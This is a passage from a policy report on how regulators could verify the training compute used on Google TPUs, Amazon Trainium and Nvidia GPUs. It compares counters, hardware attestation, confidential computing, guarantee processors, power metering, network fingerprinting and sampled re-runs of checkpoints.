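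Google's monitoring library samples 10 microseconds of activity in every second, whereas Nvidia's hardware averages activity over the whole measurement period. The GPU's clock speed is still sampled at a single moment, so one reading can be too high or too low.

Pedersen and colleagues first ran matrix multiplications of known sizes on two generations of GPU in four number formats. After they corrected for padding, their measure predicted utilization to within 2 percentage points. They then compared the measure with figures that 608 real training jobs had calculated for themselves, and found a correlation of 0.78.

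Some of the disagreement came from the jobs' own calculations. One job on 288 GPUs reported a utilization of 54.27 percent, while the counters showed 25.58 percent, because its software used a FLOP formula that did not fit the model's design. A developer's own throughput figures can therefore be badly wrong without any intent to deceive.

Pedersen and colleagues all work for Nvidia, so this is another case of a vendor testing its own counters. They also note that nobody had rigorously studied the counters' accuracy, even though Nvidia's GPUs had been on sale for years. But anyone can buy an H100, attach a power meter and repeat the experiment. Outsiders could not do that with a TPU before 2026, and they still cannot buy a Trainium chip.

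Like Google's utilization metrics, Nvidia's measure does not identify the number format.

The operator of an independent cloud has much the same power over its records as Google or Amazon has over theirs. It controls the host that runs the tenant's virtual machine, keeps the allocation log and writes the bill. If it understated a tenant's hours, Nvidia would usually have no records of its own to check the figure against.

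Nvidia also has financial ties to the clouds and their customers. It has invested in CoreWeave and other clouds, and it bought Anthropic shares in the same private sale as Broadcom. However, it has much less to gain from understating one developer's compute than Google has from understating Gemini's.

| What a verifier wants to know | Nvidia GPU in an independent cloud | TPU or Trainium rented from its maker |
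|---|---|---|
| How many chips the operator has | Nvidia's sales records can contradict the operator | The operator has its own production records; suppliers hold some outside evidence |
| Which chips a tenant had, and for how long | Operator's log and tenant's bill | Operator's log and tenant's bill |
| What a counter measures | Nvidia decides, but anyone can buy a GPU and test it | Google or Amazon decides; outsiders can test rented chips and, since 2026, TPUs they buy |
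| Whether an update changed a counter | Many competing clouds could notice | Tenants could notice |
| Whether the operator has a reason to misreport | Depends on its ties to the tenant | Depends on its ties to the tenant, and on whether it develops competing models |

Separating the vendor from the operator therefore helps a verifier most with counting chips and testing what the counters mean, but it helps little with finding out how much computation one tenant used. When a developer runs its own Nvidia GPUs or purchased TPUs, the verifier also loses the benefit of an operator independent of the developer.

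## Can cryptographic attestation make the figures checkable?

Attestation can show that a reading came from a particular chip running particular software and was not changed afterward, but not that the chip counted correctly. Google also makes the TPUs, controls the keys that identify them and runs the systems that check their reports. Attestation could therefore help a verifier catch a tenant who falsifies readings, but it offers much less protection against Google or Amazon.

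### How attestation works

An attestation is a signed statement from hardware about its identity and the software it is running. The device signs with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone changes a single digit of the statement, the check fails.

The process usually has four steps:

1. The manufacturer fixes a private key in the hardware, where ordinary software cannot read it. It also issues a certificate, a signed document confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine device.
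2. When the device starts, a protected circuit measures the software before running it. A measurement is a short fingerprint calculated from the program's code, and any change to the code produces a different fingerprint.
3. A verifier sends the device a fresh random number. The device signs a report that contains this number and the measurements, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
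4. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, and the certificate against the manufacturer's own public key. It then compares the measurements with those of software it has approved.

The component and key on which everything else depends are called the root of trust.

Attestation covers only what the device measures. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of a system that Meta built to process WhatsApp messages with AI in protected hardware. The audit found 28 issues, including eight serious ones that could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy protections. Trail of Bits' first lesson is never to trust data outside the measurement.

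The same lesson applies to a meter. Suppose a program calculates utilization from a peak rate stored in a settings file, and the device measures the program but not the file. Anyone who can edit the file could halve the reported utilization by doubling the peak rate, and the attestation report would still be valid. An administrator might also alter a program after the device has measured it, unless the system prevents this.

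### What a signed usage reading would add

If a rented TPU signed each reading before it reached the tenant's virtual machine, the tenant could withhold a reading but could not change it without invalidating the signature.

The signed reading would need to include the chip's identity, a measurement of its firmware, the number format and the period covered. A running total would be more useful than a percentage, because it would still cover any period whose readings were lost. The chip would also have to sign a count of its restarts, because a restart might reset the total to zero.

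Such records would need little storage. If every chip in a full Ironwood pod signed one total per hour, a 90-day rental would produce 19.9 million receipts, which would take up about 20 gigabytes at a kilobyte each.

A set of genuine receipts can still be incomplete. If an operator handed over receipts for only 6,216 of the pod's 9,216 chips, a run of 1.32 × 10^26 FLOP would appear to have used 8.9 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold. The verifier would need a reliable list of the chips, from allocation logs or a supplier's delivery records, to notice that 3,000 receipts were missing.

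A signature also cannot show that a counter is faulty. If a firmware update lowered a chip's reported duty cycle from 40 to 30 percent, as in the earlier example, the chip would still sign the lower figure. But the signed reading would include a new firmware measurement, so the verifier would know that the firmware had changed and could run a test program on both versions.

Neither Google nor Amazon is known to offer signed usage readings. What they have built so far mostly attests to identity and software.

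### Titan, Titanium and Private AI Compute

Google's Titanium security architecture uses two kinds of root of trust. Titan is a separate security chip on the motherboard that checks a machine's startup software. Caliptra is an open-source design that chipmakers build into the silicon of their chips, including TPUs. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, Caliptra measures a chip's firmware and configuration and signs the measurements with a key unique to that chip. An attacker with physical access might tamper with the wiring around a separate security chip, but would find it harder to interfere with a root of trust built into the processor.

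Google extended Titanium to TPUs, starting with the sixth generation, for a service called Private AI Compute. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the service lets a phone send sensitive material, such as messages or screen contents, to Gemini models in a data center without exposing it to Google's staff. The servers that handle the requests use enclaves, areas of an AMD processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. The models run on what Google calls a hardened TPU platform, where administrators cannot log in and only attested software can run.

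Titan chips in these machines have keys from the factory, and Google's internal systems check their reports. The phone relies on the result. It encrypts its request with a public key, and Google's key store holds the matching private key. The key store decrypts the request only for a server that has an authorization token. Borg Prime, which assigns work across Google's network, issues the token after verifying the server's attestation report.

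Google hired NCC Group, the firm that reviewed Nitro's design for Amazon, to assess the service. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) presents the results. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the project, which began in April 2025. They reviewed the overall architecture, including the hardened TPU platform, and then examined selected components in detail, including the software for attested connections and the log of approved programs. They did not examine the TPU platform in detail, so the detailed reviews provide little evidence about the security of the TPU's own keys and firmware. The whole assessment excluded AMD's enclave technology and the phone apps.

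The main findings were:

- An attacker might link a request to a particular user by comparing the times of messages. The consultants rated this difficult to exploit.
- An attacker could overload parts of the system and deny service to legitimate users.
- The software for attested connections did not keep a full record of the messages exchanged while setting up a connection, which might allow some attacks. The consultants rated the overall risk low.

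Some of the smaller observations matter more for an outside verifier. Google's instructions for tracing a program back to its source did not include a way to confirm that the approval keys were genuine, so the check would have passed with an attacker's keys. Anderson and colleagues could not tell whether the log covered all the settings that affected security. They lacked permission to use Google's internal systems, so for one test they watched over a screen share while Google's staff made programs crash.

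The consultants concluded that the service gives users strong protection against a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose their data, for example by making Borg Prime issue a fraudulent token to a modified server. They considered this unavoidable with current technology, because the hardware that runs a model has to process the data in readable form. The public therefore has to trust whoever built that hardware.

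At the time, an auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to check whether the service was running the approved software. Google had begun publishing the fingerprints of its programs and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. A second firm later audited another part of the service, its "secure server-side memory." The audit, dated September 2026, appears in a list of related work beside Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025).

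### TPU 8tx

Private AI Compute protects people who use Google's own services, but companies that rent TPUs have not had the same protection. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* states that customers cannot attach TPUs to Confidential VMs, its virtual machines for confidential computing (hardware protection that hides a tenant's code and data from the operator).

Google announced TPU 8tx on 9 November 2026. *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that it is the first cloud TPU system with confidential computing enforced by hardware. It combines the TPU 8t chip with AMD EPYC host processors, which prepare data and send work to the TPU.

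TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypts the memory of each virtual machine so that the host's own software cannot read it. On TPU 8tx, SEV also checks each TPU's identity and security configuration before allowing the chip direct access to protected memory. According to AMD, prompts and model weights (a model's learned numbers) stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, and the hardware isolates them while the TPU uses them.

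This attestation therefore covers which TPU is present and how its security is set up. Nothing in AMD's description suggests the attestation includes the number of operations performed. AMD certifies the keys in its own processors, so a signature from the host can be traced to AMD. Google presumably controls the keys that identify the TPU, but TechRadar notes that important security details remain unpublished.

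TPU 8tx does not appear to be available yet. Google Cloud still listed it as "Coming soon" in mid-November, and TechRadar cites a report linking the choice of host processor to a 2027 schedule for qualifying the system. When it arrives, some customers will be able to install it in their own data centers.

Even then, developers may not train the largest models on TPU 8tx. Google promotes it for confidential inference and small-scale training, and promotes the ordinary TPU 8t for large training runs. Unless Google extends TPU 8tx's protection to TPU 8t, attested TPUs may account for few of the runs that exceed a compute threshold.

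### Nitro and Trainium

Amazon's Nitro system can also produce signed reports. A Nitro Enclave is an isolated virtual machine inside a tenant's larger one, and Nitro signs a report of the software loaded into it. NitroTPM provides measurements for an ordinary virtual machine by imitating a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in most modern PCs that records the software a machine loads as it starts. In both cases the signature can be traced to a certificate Amazon issued.

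On a Trainium machine that supports it, NitroTPM could show that the tenant had started an approved operating system with unmodified copies of the Neuron driver and neuron-monitor. If that system also prevented later changes, a verifier could rule out the simplest way for a tenant to falsify the FLOP rate, which is to alter this software. But the attestation would cover the software in the virtual machine, not the Trainium chip's firmware or counters. It is unclear whether the chip has its own key for signing readings.

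Amazon has also worked on encrypting the traffic between its servers, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). Encryption would protect a developer's data on the network but would not provide evidence of how much computation the chips had done.

### Where the chain of trust ends

A verifier who checks a signature has to trust whoever issued the certificate behind it. If Google designs the TPU, certifies its key and decides which firmware is approved, all the evidence depends on trusting Google.

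Suppose Google wanted to report that a pod training Gemini had averaged 28 percent utilization when the true figure was 40. It could write firmware that undercounted and add that firmware to the approved list. It could also certify a key for a computer that only imitates a TPU, and have that computer sign whatever readings Google chose. A regulator would see valid signatures in both cases.

Google did not design Titanium to prevent this. Google Cloud lists the attackers it had in mind as rogue insiders with physical or remote access and outsiders who break in. The list does not include Google itself, which is reasonable for a system meant to protect Google and its customers from everyone else.

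Attestation would still make a false report harder to produce. Without it, someone who can edit a database might change the figures for a training run. Falsifying attested figures would probably require several teams to cooperate, because different people control the firmware, the keys and the verification systems, which would mean more potential whistleblowers.

Attestation is more useful when the party under suspicion does not control the keys. Neither a tenant renting TPUs nor a company that buys and runs its own could forge Google's signature. If the Ironwood chips bought for Anthropic's use produced signed totals, a regulator would have evidence that Anthropic could not alter without Google's help. Google's stake in Anthropic weakens that evidence somewhat, but the signed totals would still be better than Anthropic's records alone.

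### Bringing in other companies

Google could reduce how much others have to trust it by having another company handle part of the attestation, as TPU 8tx does with its AMD host. A regulator and a developer could agree on a metering program, which the developer would run in the protected virtual machine. AMD's signature would show that the approved program was running and that neither Google nor the developer had replaced it.

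The program could record the work that the host sent to the TPU and compare that record with the chip's own counters. However, it would read those counters through an interface Google designed, and it might miss data passed directly between TPUs. Google would also have the machines in its own buildings, and attackers with physical access can sometimes defeat protections that are secure against software attacks.

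Another company could check the attestation reports instead. Google allows this for Confidential Space, a service that lets several organizations combine sensitive data without showing it to each other. Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that customers could now have Intel Trust Authority, an independent service, check the environment before they release their encryption keys. NCC Group tested an earlier version of this combination in 2025 (*Google Confidential Space Security Assessment*).

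Intel can check attestation reports convincingly because it made the processors that sign them. If Google asked Intel to check TPUs, Intel could confirm that a report was signed with a certified key and that the measurements matched an approved list, but Google would still supply the certificates and the list. An independent service could stop Google from ignoring a failed check, but it could not discover a fault that Google had built into an approved chip.

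A transparency log for firmware would address that problem more directly. This is a public list that a company can add entries to but cannot quietly remove them from. If Google had to publish the fingerprint of every firmware version in the log before using that version, it could not give a regulator one version and run another without leaving evidence. The log would also preserve the date of each change to the counters.

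A fingerprint alone does not show how a program works. To check that, outsiders would need the source code and the ability to build exactly the same firmware from it, with a matching fingerprint. They are a long way from being able to do this for TPUs. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that little public information exists about how Google extended confidential computing to TPUs.

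Google has been more open when a powerful customer asked for it. In June 2026, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla announced in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple had built a platform for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models on data from Apple devices. Lugani and Narjala list its parts as Intel's and Nvidia's confidential computing, Google's Titan chip and open-source software for the host machines. The platform does not use TPUs, but it suggests that Google could publish much more about them if a large customer or a government insisted.

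The table below compares these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who certifies the keys | Who checks the report | What the report covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI Compute on TPUs | Google for the TPU machines; AMD for the supporting servers | Google | Software on each machine |
| TPU 8tx | AMD for the host; presumably Google for the TPU | AMD's host technology checks the TPU; other details are unpublished | The TPU's identity and security configuration, and probably the host's software |
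| Nitro Enclaves and NitroTPM | Amazon | Customer, using Amazon's certificate | Software in the enclave or virtual machine |
| Confidential Space with Intel Trust Authority | Intel | Intel | The protected software environment, without TPUs |

None of these attestation reports is known to include a count of operations. Before one could be used to meter compute, the vendor would have to add a usage total to the signed data, and outsiders would have to test the counter that produced it.

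### Does confidential computing hide the readings too?

Confidential computing could make metering harder, because it is meant to stop an operator from seeing what a tenant is doing. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs Google Cloud's AI infrastructure business, told Gibson that customers need their data to stay private "even from the underlying infrastructure." Operators collect utilization readings through that same infrastructure.

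Anderson and colleagues point out that someone watching Private AI Compute's encrypted traffic could still learn the length and timing of requests. A detailed record of a chip's activity might similarly reveal, for example, how long a model's answers were or how many steps a training run had completed. A developer could reasonably object to giving a competitor such a record.

Private AI Compute restricts outgoing data by default. According to Google, the restrictions cover monitoring data and logs, and each kind of data needs its own permission to leave. To gather statistics, Google combines many users' data inside protected hardware and releases only anonymous totals. Google could presumably release a count of busy cycles under these rules, but it would have to decide to do so.

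Nvidia has already faced this choice. When an H100 GPU is in full confidential mode, Nvidia disables the performance counters so that attackers cannot use them to infer secrets. A separate developer mode turns the counters back on but removes some of the protection. The method that Pedersen and colleagues tested would therefore probably not work on a GPU in full confidential mode.

It is unclear whether TPU 8tx lets the tenant, but not Google, read the counters from inside the protected virtual machine, or whether Google has disabled some of them for everyone. On an ordinary TPU, the readings already pass through software that the tenant can switch off, so Google would not necessarily lose much. But if Google now has a hidden way to read utilization from beneath the guest, it might no longer work.

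The operator could still calculate the same upper limit on a tenant's computation from allocation and billing records, but would find it harder to estimate how much of that limit the tenant used or to tell training from inference.

A meter inside the protected environment could avoid most of this conflict. It would read the detailed counters, keep them secret and release only a signed total for the whole job. A verifier could apply a compute threshold to an hourly or monthly total without learning how the work varied from moment to moment.

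### A separate processor that issues receipts

In a report commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious version of this idea, which they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. They would seal each accelerator in an enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through this second chip, which could also observe some of the accelerator's internal state.

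The guarantee processor would sign statements about the work. Processors on many machines could exchange authenticated messages and combine their records into a single claim, for example that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP. For the Ironwood pod, a regulator might receive a signed statement that the run had stayed below 10^26 FLOP, without learning whether utilization was 15 percent or 30.

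If someone tried to open the enclosure, a sensor would trigger the erasure of the secret keys needed to sign receipts. The owner could also choose a setting that permanently disabled the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source and every party that relies on it to be able to monitor the supply chain. Rival governments could then trust the receipts without trusting each other or the chip's vendor.

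The same hardware could enforce rules as well as report on compliance. For example, it might halt an unlicensed training run above a certain size, or stop working unless the owner installed a firmware update every three months. These features are optional in the proposal, and a meter would not need them. They could make companies more reluctant to adopt the hardware, because whoever controlled the rules could shut down a data center.

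FlexHEGs could also help meter training runs that developers split between clouds. In the earlier example of an even split between two clouds, the guarantee processors in the first could attach a signed FLOP total to the partly trained model when it left. The processors in the second could then continue the count and report the full 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Google and Amazon would need compatible systems, and the second cloud would have to reject models that arrived without a total.

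Neither company could add this with a software update. They would need to make several changes to their hardware and business practices:

- Much of the data in a training run travels directly between accelerators. The guarantee processor would have to monitor those connections as well as the one to the host, without slowing them down.
- Google and Amazon would have to document the instructions their chips receive. The guarantee processor could then estimate the number of operations from the programs it saw, instead of relying on the vendor's counter.
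- Someone other than the vendor would have to create the keys, or at least watch the vendor create them. Otherwise the vendor could issue a valid key to a fake device.
- Both companies would have to let outsiders inspect their suppliers and test finished units, including by trying to break into them.
- Technicians could no longer open the part of the machine that holds the accelerator and its memory without destroying the keys. Repairs would become more expensive.

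Google and Amazon each design their own accelerators and much of the machines around them, so unlike most companies, they could add a guarantee processor without first persuading a separate chipmaker. Google could also build on Caliptra, whose design is already public. But Caliptra mainly checks a chip's identity and software, whereas a guarantee processor would have to monitor the chip's work as it happens.

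Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and support only simpler rules. They hoped that pressure from US export controls and demand for better protection of AI models would lead to funding for development. The pressure from export controls has since weakened, because in May 2025, a month after they published their report, the US government withdrew the export framework they cited.

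FlexHEGs would also not cover the chips already in use. The million Ironwood chips in Anthropic's deal have no guarantee processors, and neither do the Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips that serve Claude. Even if Google and Amazon adopted the design in their next generation, verifiers would need other evidence for the older chips for years.

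## What can be measured without the vendor's counters?

A verifier can count accelerators, meter their electricity, observe their network traffic and re-run samples of their work without reading a performance counter. Most of these checks also work on chips already in use, because they need no new hardware inside the accelerator. Counting and metering can establish chip-hours fairly well. Converting chip-hours or energy into FLOP is harder because it requires knowing how a particular chip behaves.

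*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines such checks for a difficult case, in which a chip's designer, operator and user may all cooperate to mislead a foreign government. Google fills all three roles when it trains Gemini.

### Counting the chips

TSMC manufactures the chips for both companies. Broadcom and MediaTek help Google turn its TPU designs into finished products, and Amazon has partners that do similar work on Trainium. These suppliers' sales records cover even the TPUs that Google never sells or rents. The supply chain is also shorter than Nvidia's, whose chips may pass through server builders, distributors and many small resellers, as Avellar and Grunewald describe. However, the suppliers depend on Google and Amazon for large orders, so they are not entirely neutral sources.

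Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping documents and warehouse records, though they rate this "Low" for effectiveness, partly because companies can forge documents. Inspectors can then compare the serial numbers in a data center with those records. After the alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald also want inspectors to test whether the equipment works and check its labels for tampering.

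Inspectors can check a random sample of machines instead of every one. If 5 percent of the 2,304 host computers in a full Ironwood pod were missing or fake, an inspector who checked 60 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

Scher and Thiergart think inspections could start immediately if governments agreed to them. A chip count can go out of date as soon as someone moves a chip, so they would add security cameras. Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors visit data centers during construction to check for hidden rooms.

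### Metering electricity at each server

An accurate chip count gives an upper limit on how much computation was possible, and an electricity meter can show when the chips were running. Baker and colleagues propose putting a meter on the unit that supplies power to each server. Multiplying the server's active hours by its number of chips gives chip-hours. Tamper-evident packaging would show whether anyone had opened the meter, cameras could catch someone bypassing it, and inspectors would look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. Inspectors could read the meters on site with the operator watching, as nuclear inspectors do with their own instruments.

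*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that power readings are hard to falsify without physically modifying the equipment. The main choice is where to measure. A single meter for a whole building is cheap but also measures the power used by cooling and every other machine inside. A meter on each chip would be more precise but might require a new server design. For Ironwood, one meter per host is a reasonable compromise and would take 2,304 meters per pod.

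Google put a full Ironwood pod at nearly 10 megawatts when it announced the chip. Suppose the pod draws exactly 10 megawatts under heavy load, or about 1,085 watts per chip, including each chip's share of the supporting equipment. Over 90 days it would use

10 megawatts × 2,160 hours = 21,600 megawatt-hours

At 1.085 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour, 21,600 megawatt-hours equals 19.9 million chip-hours, the most that a pod of 9,216 chips can run in 90 days. If the operator claimed that half the pod was switched off the whole time, the other half could have used only 10,800 megawatt-hours, and the operator would have to account for the rest.

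A lower reading gives a range of possible chip-hours. Suppose the meter recorded 10,800 megawatt-hours. If every active chip drew the full 1,085 watts, the pod ran for 10 million chip-hours. If chips doing lighter work might draw as little as 60 percent of that power, the same energy could cover up to 16.6 million chip-hours. Separate meters on each host would narrow the range by showing which hosts were active and when.

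### Why energy gives only a loose estimate of FLOP

To estimate the number of operations from a meter reading, a verifier needs the energy cost of each operation:

energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead

Overhead is the electricity used for everything except the calculations, such as cooling and keeping idle circuits powered. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the other terms on Nvidia A100 GPUs. An operation used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a 25-fold range. The number format caused most of the variation. Even among 16-bit operations, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some numbers make more transistors switch than others.

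A twofold range in energy per operation is enough to leave it unclear whether the Ironwood pod exceeded a 10^26 FLOP threshold. If 3 of its 10 megawatts are overhead, the remaining 7 would supply 5.4 × 10^13 joules over 90 days. At 0.5 to 1 picojoule per 16-bit operation, that is enough for between 5.4 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The overhead and the energy per operation are both assumptions, since Kimpson and colleagues did not test TPUs.

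Kimpson and colleagues also calculated how much undeclared work could go unnoticed if a verifier had only the energy total and knew the format of the declared work. For an A100, the upper limit was 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in that format over the period, which is possible because undeclared work may use a faster format. This limit is cautious because it assumes that every unknown favors the operator at once. In an experiment, they matched the energy use of an honest run while doing extra work equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity. The same share of the Ironwood pod's 16-bit capacity over 90 days would be 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

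Verifiers can reduce the worst case from 1.16 to 0.34 if they re-run the declared work on the same model of chip, measure the energy it needs, and know the operator's clock speed. A power meter cannot show the clock speed, and without it the figure stays near 1. Further assumptions about the type of undeclared work and the overhead reduce the figure to 0.059, which would be about 10^25 FLOP for the pod.

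These results may be too favorable for a real inspection. Kimpson and colleagues read energy from a counter on Nvidia's chip. A meter on the power cable would also measure the energy used for cooling and lost in the power supply, which would widen the uncertainty. The researchers have not yet extended the calculation from one chip to a data center, where an operator can also choose how to divide the work among machines.

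### Recognizing work by its power use

Moment-to-moment changes in a chip's power use can show what kind of work it is doing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip running 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Training was easiest to recognize when the chip updated the model's parameters, because this step depends on memory speed and causes a brief dip in power.

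Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the others. It caught at least 99 percent of recordings for three of the four. For the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 percent, depending on the model, and adding a rule raised this to at least 98 percent.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggested that inspectors record a chip's power use while it runs approved work, then check later power use for anything that does not match. Kimpson (2026) tested this on one H200 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The system detected all 188 periods of training that alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

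At that error rate, with one false alarm per host every 8.8 hours, the 2,304 hosts in an Ironwood pod would produce about 6,300 false alarms a day. Inspectors could investigate only when many hosts raised alarms together, since a large training run uses many machines at once, but nobody has tested that rule on a pod.

The method also depends on good initial recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the system raised an alarm during 99.97 percent of later idle time, which made the mistake obvious. But if someone secretly ran training on the chip during the initial recordings, the system could later miss training without any sign of a fault.

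A verifier could avoid this by making the recordings on its own chip, where it controls the work, but they would have to match the operator's chips closely enough. Some evidence is encouraging, since the energy use that Kimpson and colleagues measured differed by only 2 to 3 percent among A100s of the same model. They did not measure the difference between generations. A verifier would need new recordings for each model of TPU and Trainium chip.

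### Observing the network

Baker and colleagues consider recording a random sample of the traffic between chips and checking it against the operator's declaration. Sampling is necessary because a single recording device could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds.

Recorders on the links between individual chips would reveal the most, but those links are usually proprietary and carry terabytes per second. Adding a recorder could require the vendor to redesign them. This is especially hard for TPUs because Google's own links connect all 9,216 chips in an Ironwood pod. Recorders on the data center's ordinary network would miss much of the traffic within the pod. On Trainium, they would miss the NeuronLink traffic inside each server. If Amazon encrypted the traffic between servers, a verifier would also need the keys or a secure way to have the operator decrypt samples.

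Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the traffic instead of reading it. For example, groups of 128 chips could communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the data center. The slow connections would be fast enough to deliver text to users but too slow for ordinary large-scale training. Scher and Thiergart rate this "High" for feasibility and think it could be ready in less than a year. However, it might interfere with image and video services, and better methods of training over slow connections could make it ineffective.

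Where to limit connection speed depends on the chip. At peak 8-bit speed, a group of 128 Ironwood chips would need at least 5.4 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, but a full pod could do so in 27 days. Slowing the connections into and out of the pod would therefore achieve little. Google would have to divide the pod into small groups, and inspectors would have to confirm that no fast links joined them. A 144-chip Trainium3 system would need almost nine years, so limiting the connections between such systems could be enough.

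A verifier could also monitor the data entering and leaving the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that calculates fingerprints of all this data. The verifier receives only the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to show in a secure facility that its declared work accounts for the corresponding data. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

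This would make it harder for a developer to train a model secretly and then use it outside the building, but it would not measure how much the chips computed. The device is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. For large sites, they suggest splitting the work among many units, perhaps one per TPU pod.

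The main weakness they identify is that an AI model may give slightly different answers when it repeats the same work. A verifier has to tolerate those differences, which leaves some room to hide data in the answers. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could send out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. If re-runs reproduced the original answers exactly, most of that room would disappear.

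### Re-running samples of the work

During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. A verifier can check a declared run by repeating the training from one checkpoint to the next and comparing the result with the saved copy. Suppose a 90-day run has a checkpoint every hour, and 10 percent of the 2,160 intervals are false. A verifier who re-runs 30 intervals chosen at random would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one false one. If the original job used a full Ironwood pod, the re-runs would take 30 hours on another full pod, or about 45 days on a 256-chip slice working at the same speed per chip.

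A match shows that the declared program can produce the declared result, but not that the operator ran it, because someone might construct records that pass the test. Baker and colleagues suggest further conditions to make such records difficult to construct, such as requiring the training data to be in a random order that the verifier can check. Researchers have tested these conditions only in limited experiments.

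The verifier also needs closely matching hardware and software. Computers round fractional numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. That order can depend on the chip, the compiler and the number of chips working together. Cankaya and colleagues note that inference can already be repeated exactly if all these conditions stay the same. A verifier checking work done on TPUs would therefore want TPUs, the same version of Google's compiler, and a record of the operator's settings. Checking work done on Trainium would require Amazon's equivalents.

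But if the verifier's TPU had the same hidden fault as the operator's, both would give the same wrong answer. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the program to run on another company's chips and checking that the results are approximately equal. A verifier could also imitate the original chip in software, but one expert they interviewed estimated that this would take about 10,000 times the resources of normal operation, so it would be practical only for tiny samples.

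Once a verifier has confirmed the declared work, it can compare the chip-hours that work needed with the chip-hours on the meters. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming that the operator worked efficiently, so that it cannot hide extra work by claiming to have been slow. Take the earlier model that needed 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and suppose the operator says that training it in 16-bit format occupied the full pod for 90 days. That implies a model FLOPs utilization of 51 percent:

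| Best utilization the verifier considers possible | Chip-hours the declared work needed | Chip-hours left unexplained | Most FLOP those hours could hide, at the 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16.9 million | 3.0 million | 5 × 10^25 |
| 80% | 12.6 million | 7.3 million | 1.2 × 10^26 |

The unexplained hours are too few for a second run of 10^26 FLOP at 60 percent efficiency, but would be enough at 80 percent. The verifier therefore needs a good independent estimate of how efficiently a TPU can train such a model. An honest operator has unexplained hours in both cases, so the rules would also have to allow for ordinary inefficiency.

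### What a verifier could learn from its own TPUs

Now that Google sells TPUs, a verifier could in principle own a reference machine and test it without relying on any readings from Google. It could attach a power meter, run known numbers of operations in each format, and measure the energy they use. It could also find the highest utilization that different kinds of training achieve, record their power patterns, and re-run samples of declared work.

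Patel and colleagues reported a price of about $25,000 per Ironwood chip for Anthropic's purchase. At that price, the four chips in one host would cost $100,000 and be enough for many energy tests. A 256-chip slice for re-running larger jobs would cost $6.4 million, and a full pod $230 million. It is unclear whether Google would sell a small system at that price, since its known buyers order far more. A verifier would also need a separate machine for each generation it wanted to check.

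Google would know who the buyer was and could supply chips or firmware that behaved differently from those it uses itself. To reduce this risk, the verifier could choose its chips at random from a delivery to another customer. It could also physically examine some of them. Baker and colleagues describe removing a chip's layers one at a time and scanning them to work out how many operations it can perform per clock cycle. This is expensive and destroys the chip, but it gives a peak rate that doesn't depend on the vendor's specifications. The verifier would still rely on Google for the compiler and firmware updates.

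A verifier cannot yet buy Trainium chips, but it can rent them to time known calculations and re-run samples. It could meter their electricity only at a site Amazon does not own, such as an AWS AI Factory.

### How the checks compare

The readiness column below gives Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates where available. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technical checks, which they expect a determined government could get around until researchers make substantial progress. They found that most of the research problems had received little or no work by early 2025.

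| Check | What it can prove | Intrusiveness | Remaining dependence on the vendor | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply records and inspections | How many chips exist at known sites, and so the most they could compute | Low for records; high for inspections | Suppliers rely on the vendor's orders; peak rates need testing | Inspections possible immediately |
| Electricity meters on servers | Approximate chip-hours, and a loose range for FLOP | Moderate: equipment and visits on site | Energy costs need calibration on the vendor's chips | No separate estimate |
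| Power patterns | Whether a chip's activity resembles the declared work | High at first, if inspectors must see the code; moderate later | New recordings for each chip model | High feasibility, under 2 years |
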